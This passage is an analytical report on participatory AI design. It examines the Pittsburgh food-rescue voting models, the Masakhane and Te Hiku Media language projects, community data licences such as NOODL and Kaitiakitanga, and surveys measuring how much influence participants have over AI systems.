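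In 2024 the charity's software platform, Food Rescue Hero, introduced a tool called Suggested Nonprofits. According to Food Rescue Hero's *Harnessing Data for Fairer Food Distribution*, the tool grew out of work with Min Kyung Lee, who led the WeBuildAI research. It removes organisations that are closed or can't take the food, then favours those that are close to the donor or haven't had a donation for a while. The platform's description mentions no models of individual people and no voting, so there is no evidence that the system from the 2019 study went into regular use.

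In the study, the charity's staff gave travel time and the date of the last donation much more weight than anything else. The other groups gave most factors roughly equal weight, and one volunteer was troubled that staff cared so little about poverty and access to food. The tool now in use ranks organisations by the two factors staff cared about most. Food Rescue Hero says it would like to add data on food insecurity, but that the data are too patchy across the areas it serves. This practical difficulty may explain why the tool is closer to what staff wanted than to what the volunteer wanted.

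The new tool may nevertheless have made the distribution fairer. In *People Over Algorithms*, Ridge reports that the platform's sites in the lowest quarter for donations have since doubled the number they receive. This is encouraging but hard to interpret without a comparison group, because some sites that had an unusually quiet period would have recovered anyway.

Staff did learn from the participation. One employee had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, but began to doubt this after seeing how much the volunteers' models varied. Employees also discovered that they disagreed about whether to favour large or medium-sized organisations. What staff learned could improve dispatchers' decisions even if the models were never used to vote.

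### Choosing among other people's options

The participants decided how much each factor mattered, but only for factors the researchers had chosen. The researchers used the ones that stakeholders had mentioned most often in earlier interviews and that had reliable data. For example, a volunteer who thought the charity should consider whether families had anywhere to cook couldn't add that to the model.

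Robertson and Salehi (2020) argue in *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* that this is a general weakness of systems that collect and combine preferences. They studied San Francisco, where an algorithm assigned children to public schools based on their families' rankings. The district introduced the system in 2011, hoping to make access fairer and classrooms more diverse. In 2018 it voted to replace the system, which had made segregation worse.

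According to Robertson and Salehi, one of three doubtful assumptions such systems make is that people have fixed preferences to report. In San Francisco, parents had to form their preferences by researching up to 72 elementary schools, often by asking friends, and well-off white parents tended to favour the same few schools. Similarly, in Pittsburgh, one employee's written rules favoured poorer areas, but her answers to the paired questions favoured short drives. She chose the model based on her answers as more realistic. A different method might have recorded her as favouring poorer areas.

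Another assumption is that people's preferences include everything that matters to them. A parent without a car might rank a nearby school first only because there was no bus to a better one. An advisory council of African American parents wanted good programmes in neighbourhoods that lacked them, but a parent couldn't ask for that by ranking existing schools.

The third assumption is that combining everyone's preferences gives a good result for the group. Robertson and Salehi point out that San Francisco's schools would have stayed heavily segregated even if every child had got their first choice.

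They still think the method can build trust where people have fairly equal power and resources, and cite WeBuildAI in support. They also recommend WeBuildAI's practice of asking people about a system's rules as well as its results, and would add public discussion. But power in Pittsburgh wasn't especially equal, since a small pantry may depend on the charity for food.

*The Right to AI* (2025) cites WeBuildAI as evidence that participation can align an algorithm's output with local values. A safer claim is that the algorithm reflected the values of 23 people, as far as eight factors could express them.

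### When a model outlasts its owner's views

A model is a proxy for a person who doesn't take part in each decision. Delgado, Yang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Stakeholder Participation in AI* that the model can keep voting indefinitely even if that person's preferences change. One researcher who had built a system to allocate resources told them that many people's priorities were very different by the end of the process, and that modelling them was like "trying to hit a moving target".

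This was already a problem in the Pittsburgh simulation. Eight participants dropped out because their schedules or jobs changed. They left before the session in which people inspected their models and chose between them, but their models' votes were still counted. The researchers planned to let people update their models online, which would help those who remembered to. A charity could also retire any model that its owner hadn't confirmed within a year, but this would exclude the votes of people too busy to reply.

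### The people who eat the food

No one took part as a client of the pantries and shelters. Lee and colleagues explain that clients usually don't know where the food comes from, so they would have found it hard to judge how the service affects drivers and donors. For privacy reasons, the charity also had no contact details for clients. Employees of the recipient organisations spoke for them instead.

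Clients were therefore two steps away from the vote, because a model represented an employee who represented them. Employees who serve clients every day may understand their needs well but can have different interests. A pantry manager may prefer one large, easily handled delivery, while clients may prefer smaller ones that arrive while the food is fresh. One of the eight recipient organisations was an animal shelter, and its model had as many votes as the model for a pantry serving 500 people a month. The researchers recognised the gap and planned to teach clients how the service works, then recruit them for a later version.

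### Nobody can vote on every delivery

The best defence of voting models is that they give people some say in decisions that are too frequent and too quick to put to a vote. The researcher who spoke of a moving target also told Delgado and colleagues that people can't keep "voting like 100 times a day", especially when each decision has to take about a minute. The Pittsburgh software produced its recommendations in about five seconds. Without it, a dispatcher would decide alone or follow someone else's formula. Either would give a volunteer less say than a model that predicts that volunteer's choice correctly five times out of six.

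This is a good reason to let models rank individual deliveries, but it doesn't apply to decisions that come up once or twice a year, such as which factors to use, how to weight each group and whether to keep the system. People could make those decisions in a meeting. Clients could also contribute without knowing how dispatching works, because they know whether the food reaches them in time and whether they can cook it.

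## African and Māori language technology: who controls what a community makes

In Pittsburgh, donors, volunteers and pantry staff helped shape an algorithm for a charity that would own and run it. People who speak a neglected language can go further by collecting the data, building the software and deciding who may use both. Masakhane, a network of African language researchers, and Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, have done this. Masakhane publishes its work for anyone to use, while Te Hiku has refused to give its recordings to companies.

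### Masakhane's open network

Translation software learns mainly from pairs of matching sentences in two languages, and most of Africa's 2,000 or so languages have very few such pairs. Africa also had few researchers in the field. *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* (Nekoto, Marivate and colleagues, 2020) reports that only five of the 2,695 affiliations at the five main language technology conferences in 2018 were African. Masakhane started in 2019 at the Deep Learning Indaba, an African machine learning event. Its founders' aims included building a community of African researchers and helping to preserve the continent's languages (*Masakhane*, 2020).

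Masakhane set no entry requirements, because few people in sub-Saharan Africa go to university. It also gave nobody a fixed role. Someone who joined because they wanted schoolbooks in their own language could follow a tutorial, find a mentor and end up training translation models. Members held weekly video meetings, voted on the agendas, and shared the notes so that people who missed a meeting could catch up. Researchers from other continents could join too. They taught machine learning and learned about the languages in return.

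Within a year, more than 400 people from at least 20 countries had taken part. They published 46 benchmarks, each a trained translation model with its test score and settings, so that others could reproduce and try to improve on it. Most of the models translated English into one of 39 African languages. The 33 people who contributed benchmarks chose the languages themselves, so members controlled the research.

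They had less control over the training data. Some members created their own. Nigerians translated their undergraduate theses and personal religious stories into Yoruba and Igbo, and a Namibian brought Damara speakers together to collect phrases about traditional clothing, songs and prayers. But most of the models were trained on JW300, a collection of texts written for missionary purposes.

Eleven members checked how well the models worked on other subjects. They corrected 707 translations into nine languages in ten days, often with help from family and friends. The table gives results for four of those languages. Both columns show BLEU scores, which measure how closely two texts match on a scale from 0 to 100. The first column compares the model's output with existing translations of religious text, and the second compares its translation of a COVID-19 survey with a speaker's corrected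 version.

| Language | Religious text | COVID-19 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Dendi | 22.3 | 0.3 |
| Fon | 31.1 | 15.4 |
| Igbo | 34.9 | 11.9 |
| Yoruba | 38.6 | 85.9 |

A translation should normally match its own corrected version more closely than it matches an independent translation, so the low scores in the second column are worse than they look. Researchers who couldn't read Dendi would have had little reason to suspect that the model was useless for a health survey. The figures are rough because the survey had only 39 items and usually one person judged each language. The very high Yoruba score may partly reflect a lenient judge.

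Participation therefore improved the research, and members gained from it. More than ten later published their own work, and 86.5 per cent of those who answered the question said the community had helped them find mentors or collaborators. Other speakers had gained much less by 2020, because many of the translations weren't yet good enough to use.

### How companies could capture the value

Masakhane put its models, data and code online. The legal scholars Okorie and Omino (2025) report in *Addressing Inequitable Openness in Licences for Sharing African Data and Datasets* that several of Masakhane's later projects used the Creative Commons licence CC BY. This licence lets anyone copy, change and sell the material if they credit its makers.

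Birhane and colleagues warn that companies could use Masakhane's results to improve their products without supporting Masakhane or the people who speak the languages. The companies might then become the accepted authorities on African languages. So people could control every stage of a project and still have no say in how its results are used.

Suppose volunteers spend a year collecting 50,000 sentence pairs, and a start-up in Accra and a large American company download them on the same day. The American company already has engineers, processors and customers, so it releases an app within a month, while the start-up is still applying for a grant. Tarkowski (2026) argues in *NOODL*, a study of a new African data licence, that this head start can close the market to local developers before they have used the data.

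Okorie and Omino call the result inequitable because the licence treats people in very different positions as if they were the same. They borrow this reasoning from South Africa's Constitutional Court, which held in 2022 that the law could not treat blind and sighted readers alike when requiring permission to use copyrighted works.

Their main example is a story in which a funder puts four researchers' data in the public domain, and a large technology company turns it into a translation tool that local schools can't afford. The story draws on conversations with African developers but isn't a documented case, so it shows how the harm could happen but not how often it does. The schools would be worse off than before only if the company's product had driven out a cheaper one, since everyone could still download the data.

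### Te Hiku Media's refusal

*Future-proofing te reo with data science* (Cleary, 2024) describes Te Hiku Media, based in Kaitāia in the far north of New Zealand, as led by iwi, or tribes. Te Hiku had decades of archived Māori radio and wanted software to transcribe it. It first explained the project to elders and asked them to read phrases aloud at the station, but it needed many more voices.

In 2018, Te Hiku Media ran a public campaign in which more than 2,500 people signed up and read over 200,000 phrases in ten days. This produced more than 300 hours of speech, according to NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*. That is about seven minutes per person. Because people read set phrases, each recording already had a matching text, which saved much of the transcription work. The contributors knew they were making a dataset, unlike the people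 pictured in IBM's face dataset.

Te Hiku then withheld the recordings from companies. As Birhane and colleagues explain, the Māori involved argued that sharing the data would let outsiders with no connection to the language shape its future. They wanted Māori to build any technology based on the recordings and to benefit directly from it. This is an example of Māori data sovereignty, the principle that Māori should govern data that comes from them.

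The claim has a legal history. *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages*, a presentation on Te Hiku's work (Mahelona, 2022), reports that in 1986 the Waitangi Tribunal, which hears Māori claims against the Crown, agreed that the Māori language was a *taonga*, or treasure. The tribunal's recommendations generally don't bind the government, but later claims brought in money, and a settlement over 4G radio frequencies paid for Te Hiku's research on speech recognition.

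Te Hiku's licence takes its name from *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship. Guardians look after something on behalf of others, including later generations, so they aren't free to sell it as an owner might. Mahelona explains that the licence is meant to build Māori skills and return benefits to the people the data came from. It allows outsiders to use the data or tools if Māori benefit. The ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, reports that Te Hiku works with outside partners but requires all of them to follow the licence.

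The same principle applies to people who use Te Hiku's software. Under Te Hiku Media's terms for its transcription tool, Kaituhi, whoever uploads a recording remains its guardian and decides, according to the customs that apply to the recording, whether Te Hiku may use it to improve the service. A family could transcribe a grandparent's stories without adding them to anyone's training data.

### What refusal achieved

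Te Hiku's refusal influenced who could build with the recordings because companies had no easy substitute for them. Welfare applicants in Amsterdam had no such leverage.

Te Hiku also produced good software without a large technology company helping it gather speech. Its system recognises Māori with 92 per cent accuracy and speech that mixes Māori and English with 82 per cent, according to *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026). If those figures count words, the system gets about one word in twelve wrong in Māori and more than one in six in mixed speech. Cleary, citing Time magazine, says it outperformed similar attempts by major international companies, but that comparison dates from 2024 and commercial systems have improved quickly since. Te Hiku has also built Rongo, an app that helps learners with pronunciation. These tools benefit speakers more directly than a dataset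 does, although accuracy figures don't show how many people use them.

But Te Hiku can refuse access only to the data it holds, and companies can find Māori speech elsewhere on the internet. Te Hiku has called OpenAI's speech recognition model, Whisper, "another case study in Colonisation", in an article listed on *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License*. *Digital Colonisation 2.0* (Husband, 2026) reports that Māori experts warned in June 2026 that AI could become a new form of colonisation without stronger protections. In August, *Māori-Led AI* (Tukaki, 2026) reported on a new partnership that aims to base AI on *tikanga*, or Māori custom.

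A group that turns companies away also has to pay for its own engineers and computers. Mahelona listed $15 million in funding among Te Hiku's achievements by 2022. He also advised other communities not to store their recordings on "free" platforms such as YouTube. According to The IBR's *Teaching the machines to speak*, the government is also paying for Papa Reo, Te Hiku's seven-year project to help smaller Indigenous communities build speech tools while keeping control of their data. Few African language groups have comparable support, so Te Hiku's example is hard to copy.

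### Licences with different terms for different users

Okorie and Omino developed a compromise in 2024, the Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence (NOODL). Everyone may use the data but must credit its makers and put the same licence on any adapted version. Users in high-income countries, as the World Bank defines them, must also provide a benefit before they start using the data. The dataset's provider decides the benefit, which could be money, computing power, training or a share in developing the product.

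Lelapa AI, an African research company, preferred to distinguish Africa from everywhere else, so it wrote a licence variant called Esethu. The table compares these licences with Te Hiku's and two standard ones.

| Licence | University in Nairobi | Company in Beijing | Company in California |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC0 (public domain) | No conditions | No conditions | No conditions |
| CC BY | Credit the makers | Credit the makers | Credit the makers |
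| NOODL | Credit the makers and keep the same licence | Same as Nairobi | Same as Nairobi, plus a benefit set by the provider |
| Esethu | Terms for Africa | Terms for the rest of the world | Terms for the rest of the world |
| Kaitiakitanga | Use must benefit Māori | Use must benefit Māori | Use must benefit Māori |

The column for Beijing shows a weakness in NOODL that Tarkowski also points out, which is that location is a crude measure of who can afford to pay. The World Bank doesn't class China as a high-income country, so some of the world's largest AI companies owe nothing extra. But a Kenyan student living in London would have to offer a benefit, though the provider could ask for something small.

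Sources also disagree about what NOODL allows. Okorie and Omino write that users in Africa and other developing countries may make commercial use of the data only outside those countries. On that reading, a Kenyan start-up couldn't sell a dictation app to the people whose voices trained it. Tarkowski finds no general restriction on commercial use in the licence. The licence's wording presumably decides the matter, but a small company might want a lawyer's opinion first, an expense that a standard licence is supposed to remove.

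At least three datasets are under NOODL. Tarkowski knew of only one in April 2026, a collection of speech in Dholuo, which about five million Kenyans speak. The other two are Amara Hub's *DataTrust Africa* (2026), which offers about 350 clips from Ugandan radio, all in English so far, and a dataset of speech and text in Mvele, hosted by Mozilla Data Collective. These are too few to show whether foreign companies will pay for data or avoid it.

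Enforcement is even harder. Okorie and Omino admit that once data is online, its makers may be unable to trace who has used it, let alone take them to court, and suggest that governments set rules for AI developers instead. A model trained on Dholuo recordings without permission would show few signs of it. Te Hiku's approach depends less on detection, because outsiders can't easily misuse recordings they never receive.

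### The case for open data

Open data can bring small languages into systems that would otherwise leave them out. Only 0.057 per cent of the pages in Common Crawl, a free web archive that many AI developers use, are in African languages, according to Data Science for Social Impact's *AfirkaLLM Part 1* (2026). This research group at the University of Pretoria organised 85 contributors in 19 countries to suggest 700 web addresses for the archive to visit. The group credits this effort with adding 343,000 African-language pages, and the number of pages in Setswana nearly quadrupled.

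The group also combined existing open collections into one with 18.6 billion tokens (words or parts of words) in 256 languages. This would have been difficult if it had needed to negotiate for each source separately. Even so, 173 of the languages have fewer than a million tokens each. A company adding fifty languages to a product might pay for Swahili data, but it would probably drop a language with few speakers and little text rather than negotiate for it.

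Speakers can also benefit from software they don't control. In September 2026 the company Tether released open models that translate 19 African languages on phones without an internet connection (Whitehead, 2026, *Tether Releases Open Offline Translation Models for 19 African Languages*). A farmer who needs to read a pesticide label may care more about having a free translator than about who made it.

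Restrictions can hurt the researchers they are meant to help. Van Gassen (2026), in *Open but Incompatible*, points out that nobody can publish a dataset that combines material under two common licences, CC BY-SA and CC BY-NC. The first requires the combined dataset to allow commercial use, and the second forbids it. If three universities each had 100 hours of speech in the same language under incompatible licences, none could publish a 300-hour collection. NOODL requires adapted versions to keep the same licence, so it could add to the problem. Outsiders also can't fully check accuracy claims without access to suitable recordings.

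### Timing and money

A community can relax restrictions later, but it cannot take back an open release once others have copied it. This favours caution, especially with material that others could use to do harm. Okorie and Omino give the example of farming data that reveals the boundaries of people's land and could help someone seize it.

Waiting also has drawbacks. Te Hiku's recordings gave it leverage while Māori speech data was scarce, but that leverage will shrink as companies find other sources. For a language with few young speakers, ten years without a keyboard, a spellchecker or speech recognition may do more damage than a company profiting from the language's data. A community can avoid some of this delay by releasing tools while withholding the recordings, as Te Hiku has done, but it needs money to build the tools.

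Funders often choose the licence for African researchers' data. Okorie told Tarkowski that funders typically require grant holders to release data under CC0, and thinks funders should let people choose. In 2026, the funding programme LINGUA Africa offered grants of $250,000 for open data, models and applications (Vota, 2026, *Apply Now*). By August it had selected 26 projects covering more than 50 languages, dialects and sign languages (Whitehead, 2026, *LINGUA Africa Funds 26 Projects Covering 50+ African Languages*). A group that wanted to keep its recordings private would probably struggle to get this kind of grant.

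The supporters of openness and control overlap. Vukosi Marivate, who worked on Masakhane's 2020 paper, advised on NOODL, as did members of the Pretoria group that built the open collection. Meta helped fund the work on the licence, although it would require a company like Meta to give something in return for data.

### Who speaks for a language

Neither Masakhane nor Te Hiku can ask every speaker for permission. Digital Watch's *WS #323 New Data Governance Models for African Nlp Ecosystems* reports that Omino distinguishes the "language community", which has kept a language alive, from the "data community", which makes datasets from it. The two may want different things. A Carnegie Endowment study (2024) of Masakhane and two other African projects also found that communities had distinct and often conflicting interests.

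Masakhane's members belong mainly to the data community. Anyone may join, but the network operates online, so people without a reliable connection can hardly take part. When members vote to publish a dataset, or a group chooses to restrict one, they decide for millions of speakers who have never heard of it. The people who made the Dholuo dataset chose NOODL together in workshops, which gave them far more say than most data workers get, but other Dholuo speakers had no vote.

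Te Hiku has closer ties to the place it serves, and it sought the elders' support before it recorded anyone. But people from across New Zealand contributed to the campaign, and Te Hiku, a single organisation in the far north, became guardian of their recordings. The contributors accepted the licence by taking part, and there is no evidence that they voted on its terms or can now vote on who uses the recordings. On the scale of influence, Te Hiku controls the decisions, while someone who read phrases for seven minutes may have little say.

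Another Māori project has tried to settle guardianship more locally. *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* reports that Keegan, a university researcher, helped to make a synthetic Māori voice but decided against releasing it publicly. Keegan is discussing its future with three iwi, Waikato, Maniapoto and Raukawa, and says that guardianship should belong to them "rather than the university". This makes it clearer whose consent counts, although people within each iwi may still disagree. The project also depends on outside help, since a Wellington company donated a year of hosting and computing power.

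Local ownership doesn't determine who benefits either. Lelapa AI, which wrote the Esethu licence to protect African interests, is adding voice generation to its products and preparing to sell them outside Africa (Whitehead, 2026, *Lelapa AI Adds Voice Generation and Looks Beyond Africa*). If it succeeds, it could create skilled jobs and keep profits on the continent, but speakers whose recordings helped build the products would need a contract or licence to claim any of the money.

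NOODL's supporters promote a form called a split sheet, which records each contributor's role and percentage share in a dataset. If a foreign company paid $10,000 for a dataset, the sheet could entitle someone with a 2 per cent share to $200. This would help stop the organisers from keeping all the money. But the sheet covers only the data community, so speakers who recorded nothing would benefit only if the contributors agreed to spend some of the money on something all speakers could use, such as a free app or lessons in local schools.

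## How much say participants usually have

Masakhane and Te Hiku Media are well known partly because few communities have so much control over the technology built for them. Researchers have reviewed dozens of projects at a time to find out what is more typical. Reviews of research papers suggest that organisers usually decide what to build and then consult people about details. Catalogues of civic and public projects include many more in which people have real influence, but their compilers specifically looked for such projects.

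### Eighty research papers

Delgado and colleagues published the most detailed count in 2023, so it describes research up to then. They searched the proceedings of computing conferences for papers about designing an AI system with participatory methods, and left out papers that only called for participation or criticised it. The remaining 80 papers covered subjects including education, healthcare and content moderation. Two of the researchers coded each paper for why the project involved people, what was open to discussion, who took part and how. They resolved disagreements by talking them through.

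| What the papers reported | Papers (out of 80) |
|---|---|
| Participants helped shape the user interface | 80 |
| Project leads chose the participants | 74 |
| The same participants took part more than once | 18 |
| Participants helped shape the AI model | 8 |
| Participants helped shape the system's scope or purpose | 8 |
| Community stakeholders took part throughout | 3 |
| Participants could rule out using AI | 0 |

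In the hiring example, participants who comment on the wording of the application form would be shaping the interface. Those who set the score needed for an interview would be shaping the model, and those who decide which jobs the software should cover would be shaping its scope.

Sixty-eight of the 80 projects asked people about their preferences or values, through methods such as surveys, interviews and role play. Of these, 57 asked only once. None of the 80 had participants help plan the participation itself, as the Citizen Budget Advisors did in Grand Rapids.

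The zero in the last row partly reflects how the researchers chose the papers. Suppose tenants persuaded a housing charity to hire another caseworker instead of building an algorithm. Nobody would write a paper about designing the algorithm, so the survey would miss the tenants' success. Still, people in the projects that did go ahead did not have the choice to reject the AI system. Gautam (2024) argues in *Reconfiguring Participatory Design to Resist AI Realism* that participation limited to design input takes AI for granted, and wants organisers to also explore solutions without AI.

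The other counts depend on what each paper's authors chose to report. A paper about an interface might leave out an earlier meeting at which residents changed the project's purpose, and the survey would understate their influence. Authors may also exaggerate participants' influence, since they are describing their own work. Delgado and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed projects described in journals or policy reports, or in terms they didn't search for. These problems make small differences between the counts unreliable, but they are very unlikely to explain why all 80 projects opened the interface to discussion and only 8 opened the model.

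### Why organisers settle for less

Delgado and colleagues also invited 23 of the papers' authors to an interview, and 12 agreed. Seven worked in universities, three in industry, one at a non-profit and one in the public sector. Many had wanted to give participants more say than they managed to.

Some limits were legal. A researcher working on social welfare said that children had a stake in the system but no say in it, because the law considers them incapable of making such decisions. Others came from management. One interviewee described performance targets handed down by senior managers, and had to "fight more with management" to get stakeholders' interests prioritised. Organisers also had to include people they hadn't planned to involve, such as a project's sponsors.

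Money and deadlines made long relationships with participants difficult. One academic had started a project planned to last several years, hoping to find outside funding later. If that funding never comes, the organisers may have to leave just as participants have begun to trust them. Academics also need to publish quickly, and some projects have to fit into a single semester.

One industry researcher admitted, "when I say participatory, I mean two hours", but argued that this was better than nothing. Two hours may well be enough to find out that a form is confusing. Delgado and colleagues reply that some participation is worse than none, for example if it exploits participants or replaces a process that would have given them more power.

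These explanations come from the organisers, who have an interest in blaming circumstances. Delgado and colleagues acknowledge that they interviewed no participants. Some of the constraints are also easier to change than others, since a company's managers could set different targets but a researcher can't change the law on children's consent. Another interviewee was "a little jaded" about whether companies would change course in response to what participants wanted.

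Commercial priorities also affect whom companies talk to. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) compares 56 guidance documents with a survey of 130 AI practitioners and interviews with ten of them. The organisations that wrote the guidance, such as the OECD and Amnesty International, recommend involving stakeholders partly to shift decision-making power towards affected communities. The practitioners mainly involved people for commercial reasons, such as making a product more valuable to customers or complying with regulations. A company that sells tenant-screening software could therefore talk to landlords every week without talking to any tenants. The survey respondents aren't a representative sample of the industry, since 99 of the 130 came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for research.

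Organisers short of time often consult substitutes for the people affected. Delgado and colleagues found projects in which teachers stood in for children in the design of a robot, and trained actors played patients for a health counselling chatbot. One interviewee had colleagues at a technology company represent their own demographic groups. Other projects used models of people's preferences, as in Pittsburgh.

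User research specialists also often acted as intermediaries between participants and the people building the AI. One interviewee said that these specialists talked to participants a lot, "but I hardly got to talk to them at all". This may help explain why participants influence interfaces much more often than models, since the developers who could change the model seldom hear from participants directly.

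### Mushkani's 131 projects

The projects in Mushkani's 2026 atlas are more encouraging. Of the 131, 39 are community-led, 26 use co-design (participants and developers designing together) and 22 involve participatory governance, in which people help oversee a system or set its rules. Only six are public consultations. The table shows the stages at which people could take part, and one project can appear at several.

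| Stage | Projects | Share of the 131 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Problem formulation | 85 | 65 |
| Governance | 72 | 55 |
| Evaluation | 57 | 44 |
| Data collection | 37 | 28 |
| Deployment | 33 | 25 |
| Design | 24 | 18 |
| Model training | 16 | 12 |
| Model development | 9 | 7 |

These figures show where people took part, but not how much say they had at each stage. A system listed in a city's public register of algorithms can qualify if the register documents how the city oversees it. Residents who can send comments through such a register have much less influence than residents with votes on an oversight board, yet both could count as participating in governance. The evidence also varies in quality, with Mushkani giving 98 projects the top grade and 25 the lowest. Mushkani also marks 24 projects as candidates for further review, often because it is debatable whether they belong in the atlas.

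### Why the two surveys can't show a trend

Participants helped shape the purpose of 10 per cent of the projects in the 2023 survey, while 65 per cent of those in the 2026 atlas involved people in formulating the problem. Mushkani admitted only projects with a documented way for stakeholders to influence decisions. This rule alone could produce most of the difference, so the figures don't establish that participants gained much power in three years.

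A catalogue that leaves out projects where participants only test the interface can overstate how much say participants usually have. Suppose that, out of 1,000 projects, participants influence the system's purpose in 100, influence only something else, such as oversight, in 50, and just test the interface in 850. A survey of all 1,000 would show that participants influenced the purpose in 10 per cent. A catalogue that left out the 850 would show 100 out of 150, or 67 per cent.

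The surveys also differ in what they cover. Delgado and colleagues counted research papers, whereas Mushkani's atlas has one record per project and concentrates on public, civic and humanitarian projects. Their periods overlap, because some of the atlas's projects began as early as 2006. Mushkani warns that the atlas is neither a census nor a complete record of how the field has changed. To measure a trend, researchers would have to repeat the same search in different years with the same coding rules.

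Despite these differences, both surveys found that few people help to build models. The share was 10 per cent in the research papers, and in the atlas it was 12 per cent for training and 7 per cent for development. Decisions about the model can greatly affect equity, as the choice of what to predict did in the American hospital study. But people could influence a choice like that earlier, while formulating the problem, so they may have had a say in it even if they didn't help to build the model.

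### Which projects are easy to find

North America has 38 of the atlas's projects and Europe has 27, together half the total. Another 27 are global or span several regions. Excluding those, North America and Europe account for five in eight projects. That share may be too low, because the atlas's count by country lists 48 projects under the United States and Canada. Some projects led from those two countries probably appear as global in the regional count.

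The concentration may partly reflect where participatory projects happen, but it also reflects where people publish about them in languages the researchers searched. Mushkani relied mainly on English and German sources, and public registers like those of Amsterdam and Helsinki make European projects easy to find. If a farmers' co-operative in Kenya redesigned a crop-disease app through meetings held in Swahili, the work might leave no trace online. Groups that document their work well are easier to find, and five of the atlas's records come from Masakhane's website.

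Much of the atlas comes from an earlier review in *Frameworks, Methods and Shared Tasks*, so the two are not independent evidence. For that review, Magana Arango and Shilton collected 95 projects by searching Google, Google Scholar and YouTube in English and Spanish, and 52 per cent were from North America and Europe. They wanted variety, so they stopped searching when they no longer found projects with a new region, method, theory or form of participation. If fifty hospitals had run the same kind of workshop, one or two examples would have been enough. The collection therefore shows what people have tried, but not how common any approach is.

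In the review, projects in Africa tended to emphasise decolonisation and justice in the use of data, while those in richer regions more often aimed to make products that worked well for their users. Workshops and interviews were the most common methods overall. But Magana Arango and Shilton did not categorise projects by how much power participants had, and only 57 of the 95 projects described their methods in much detail.

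Descriptions can also be out of date or too generous. Magana Arango and Shilton describe WeBuildAI's algorithm as one that "operates" a food delivery service, although there is no evidence that the Pittsburgh charity ever put the voting models into regular use. Evidence of public participation can also disappear. Colombia's AI policy website, which had recorded it, went offline when a new government took over.

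### Reviews of narrower fields

Kallina and colleagues cite another review, in which Corbett and colleagues placed recent academic AI projects on Arnstein's ladder. Like Delgado and colleagues, they found that most projects gave participants little power over decisions.

Equal partnerships are uncommon even in research concerned with justice. *Participatory AI Justice in HCI* (Lupetti, Zaga and Cila, 2026) reviews 26 articles on participatory AI, design and justice, of which five called for or attempted such partnerships. The most common relationship, found in ten articles, was "informing", in which participants and researchers exchanged information to guide a design. Community-run organisations rarely took part, although residents of San Diego had organised to demand a role in overseeing their city's technology. Some articles were theoretical and involved no participants, so the counts cover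 what researchers propose as well as what they do.

People may get more say when less is at stake for the organiser. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (2025) applied Delgado and colleagues' four levels to 59 studies that used imagined scenarios to explore the future of technology. It classed 21 as "consult", 13 as "include" and 17 as "collaborate", so at least 30 went beyond consultation. But letting people help write a story about self-driving buses is much easier for a company than letting them change a bus it plans to sell.

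The people with the most at stake may not be included at all. *RelAItionship Building* (2025), a study of recruitment in 37 AI projects, found that researchers more often recruited people who would use a system's decisions or create its data than people whom the decisions were about. For software that advises judges on bail, that would mean recruiting judges more often than defendants.

*Participatory Design of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rambach, Gleim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies of software that helps clinical staff make decisions about diagnosis and treatment. Doctors took part in nearly all of them and nurses in many. They mostly helped to decide what the software should do, fit it into their working day and make its advice easier to understand. In several projects they also influenced which data was used or how it was labelled. Lack of time was again a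 common obstacle. The review covers only staff, so it can't show how much say patients had.

Rambach and colleagues had planned to grade how much participation each study involved, but dropped this and another planned item because the information was either missing or would have needed too much interpretation. When a study didn't mention something, they recorded it as "not reported", since it might still have happened. This is a cautious way to treat gaps, but it means we can't tell, even from a review published in October 2026, how often clinical staff shared or controlled decisions.

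Fassbender and Henderson (2024) reviewed the reasons given for using participation in data-driven projects and note that people often connect participation with more equitable projects. In the 37 clinical studies, however, fairness and bias rarely came up.

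## How to evaluate a project on each aim separately

Reviews of the field show how much say participants usually have, but judging a single project requires examining that project's own evidence. The table lists the answers to the five questions for the AI and algorithm cases.

| Case | Who was included | What they did | What they could decide | What changed because of them | Who gained or lost |
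|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM's face dataset | People in about a million online photographs | Nothing knowingly | No say | No decision | IBM and researchers gained data; the people pictured got nothing |
| Hospital risk score | Patients, through their records | Nothing knowingly | No say | No decision; researchers found the bias | Sicker Black patients could gain; effect on care unknown |
| Kidney allocation rules | Patients, donors, doctors, officials | Commented; some sat on the board | Shared | Helped rule out maximising years of life | Black patients gained, probably from a separate change; unlisted patients didn't |
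| Kidney function formula | Doctors, students, some patients | Patients testified | Consulted | Unclear | Many Black patients gained waiting time; those without old test results missed out |
| Amsterdam's Smart Check | A council speaking for welfare recipients | Questioned the plan, then objected | Consulted | City removed age but carried on | Applicants gained little; some risked needless investigation |
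| Anthropic's 2023 experiment | 1,002 Americans who followed AI | Proposed and voted on principles | Consulted | A disability principle reached Claude | Effect on users unknown |
| OpenAI's 2025 survey | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Ranked answers | Consulted | Clearer rules on political content | Effect on users unknown |
| Pittsburgh food charity | 23 staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organisations | Trained models to vote for them | Shared | More even distribution in a simulation | No evidence of regular use; clients had no vote |
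| Masakhane | More than 400 people who joined online | Made data, built and tested models | Controlled | 46 translation benchmarks | Members gained skills; companies may profit too |
| Te Hiku Media | More than 2,500 volunteers | Read phrases aloud | Te Hiku controls; volunteers may have little say | Māori speech tools | Speakers gained tools; companies didn't get the recordings |

IBM's dataset is the clearest example of including people without giving them influence. Researchers reduced the measured bias in the hospital score without any patients taking part. The Pittsburgh participants influenced how recipients were ranked, but inclusion was not broad, since nearly all of them were white and none of them ate the food. Te Hiku has two answers in the fourth column because an organisation can control a project while most contributors decide very little.

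The last column has the weakest evidence. For the kidney reforms and Smart Check, officials or researchers have published results from real use, broken down by group. For most of the others, there are only test scores, simulations or reasonable guesses.

### Evidence for each aim

Measuring inclusion requires four counts, each broken down by group: how many people the system affects, how many the organisers invited, how many came, and how many the organisers heard from. The first count is the easiest to get wrong. In *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025) interviewed 12 researchers, developers, activists and data workers about people who influence AI systems without any direct contract with them. Their examples of overlooked groups include the Hollywood writers who went on strike partly over AI. An organiser who starts from a list of customers would leave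 these writers out of every count.

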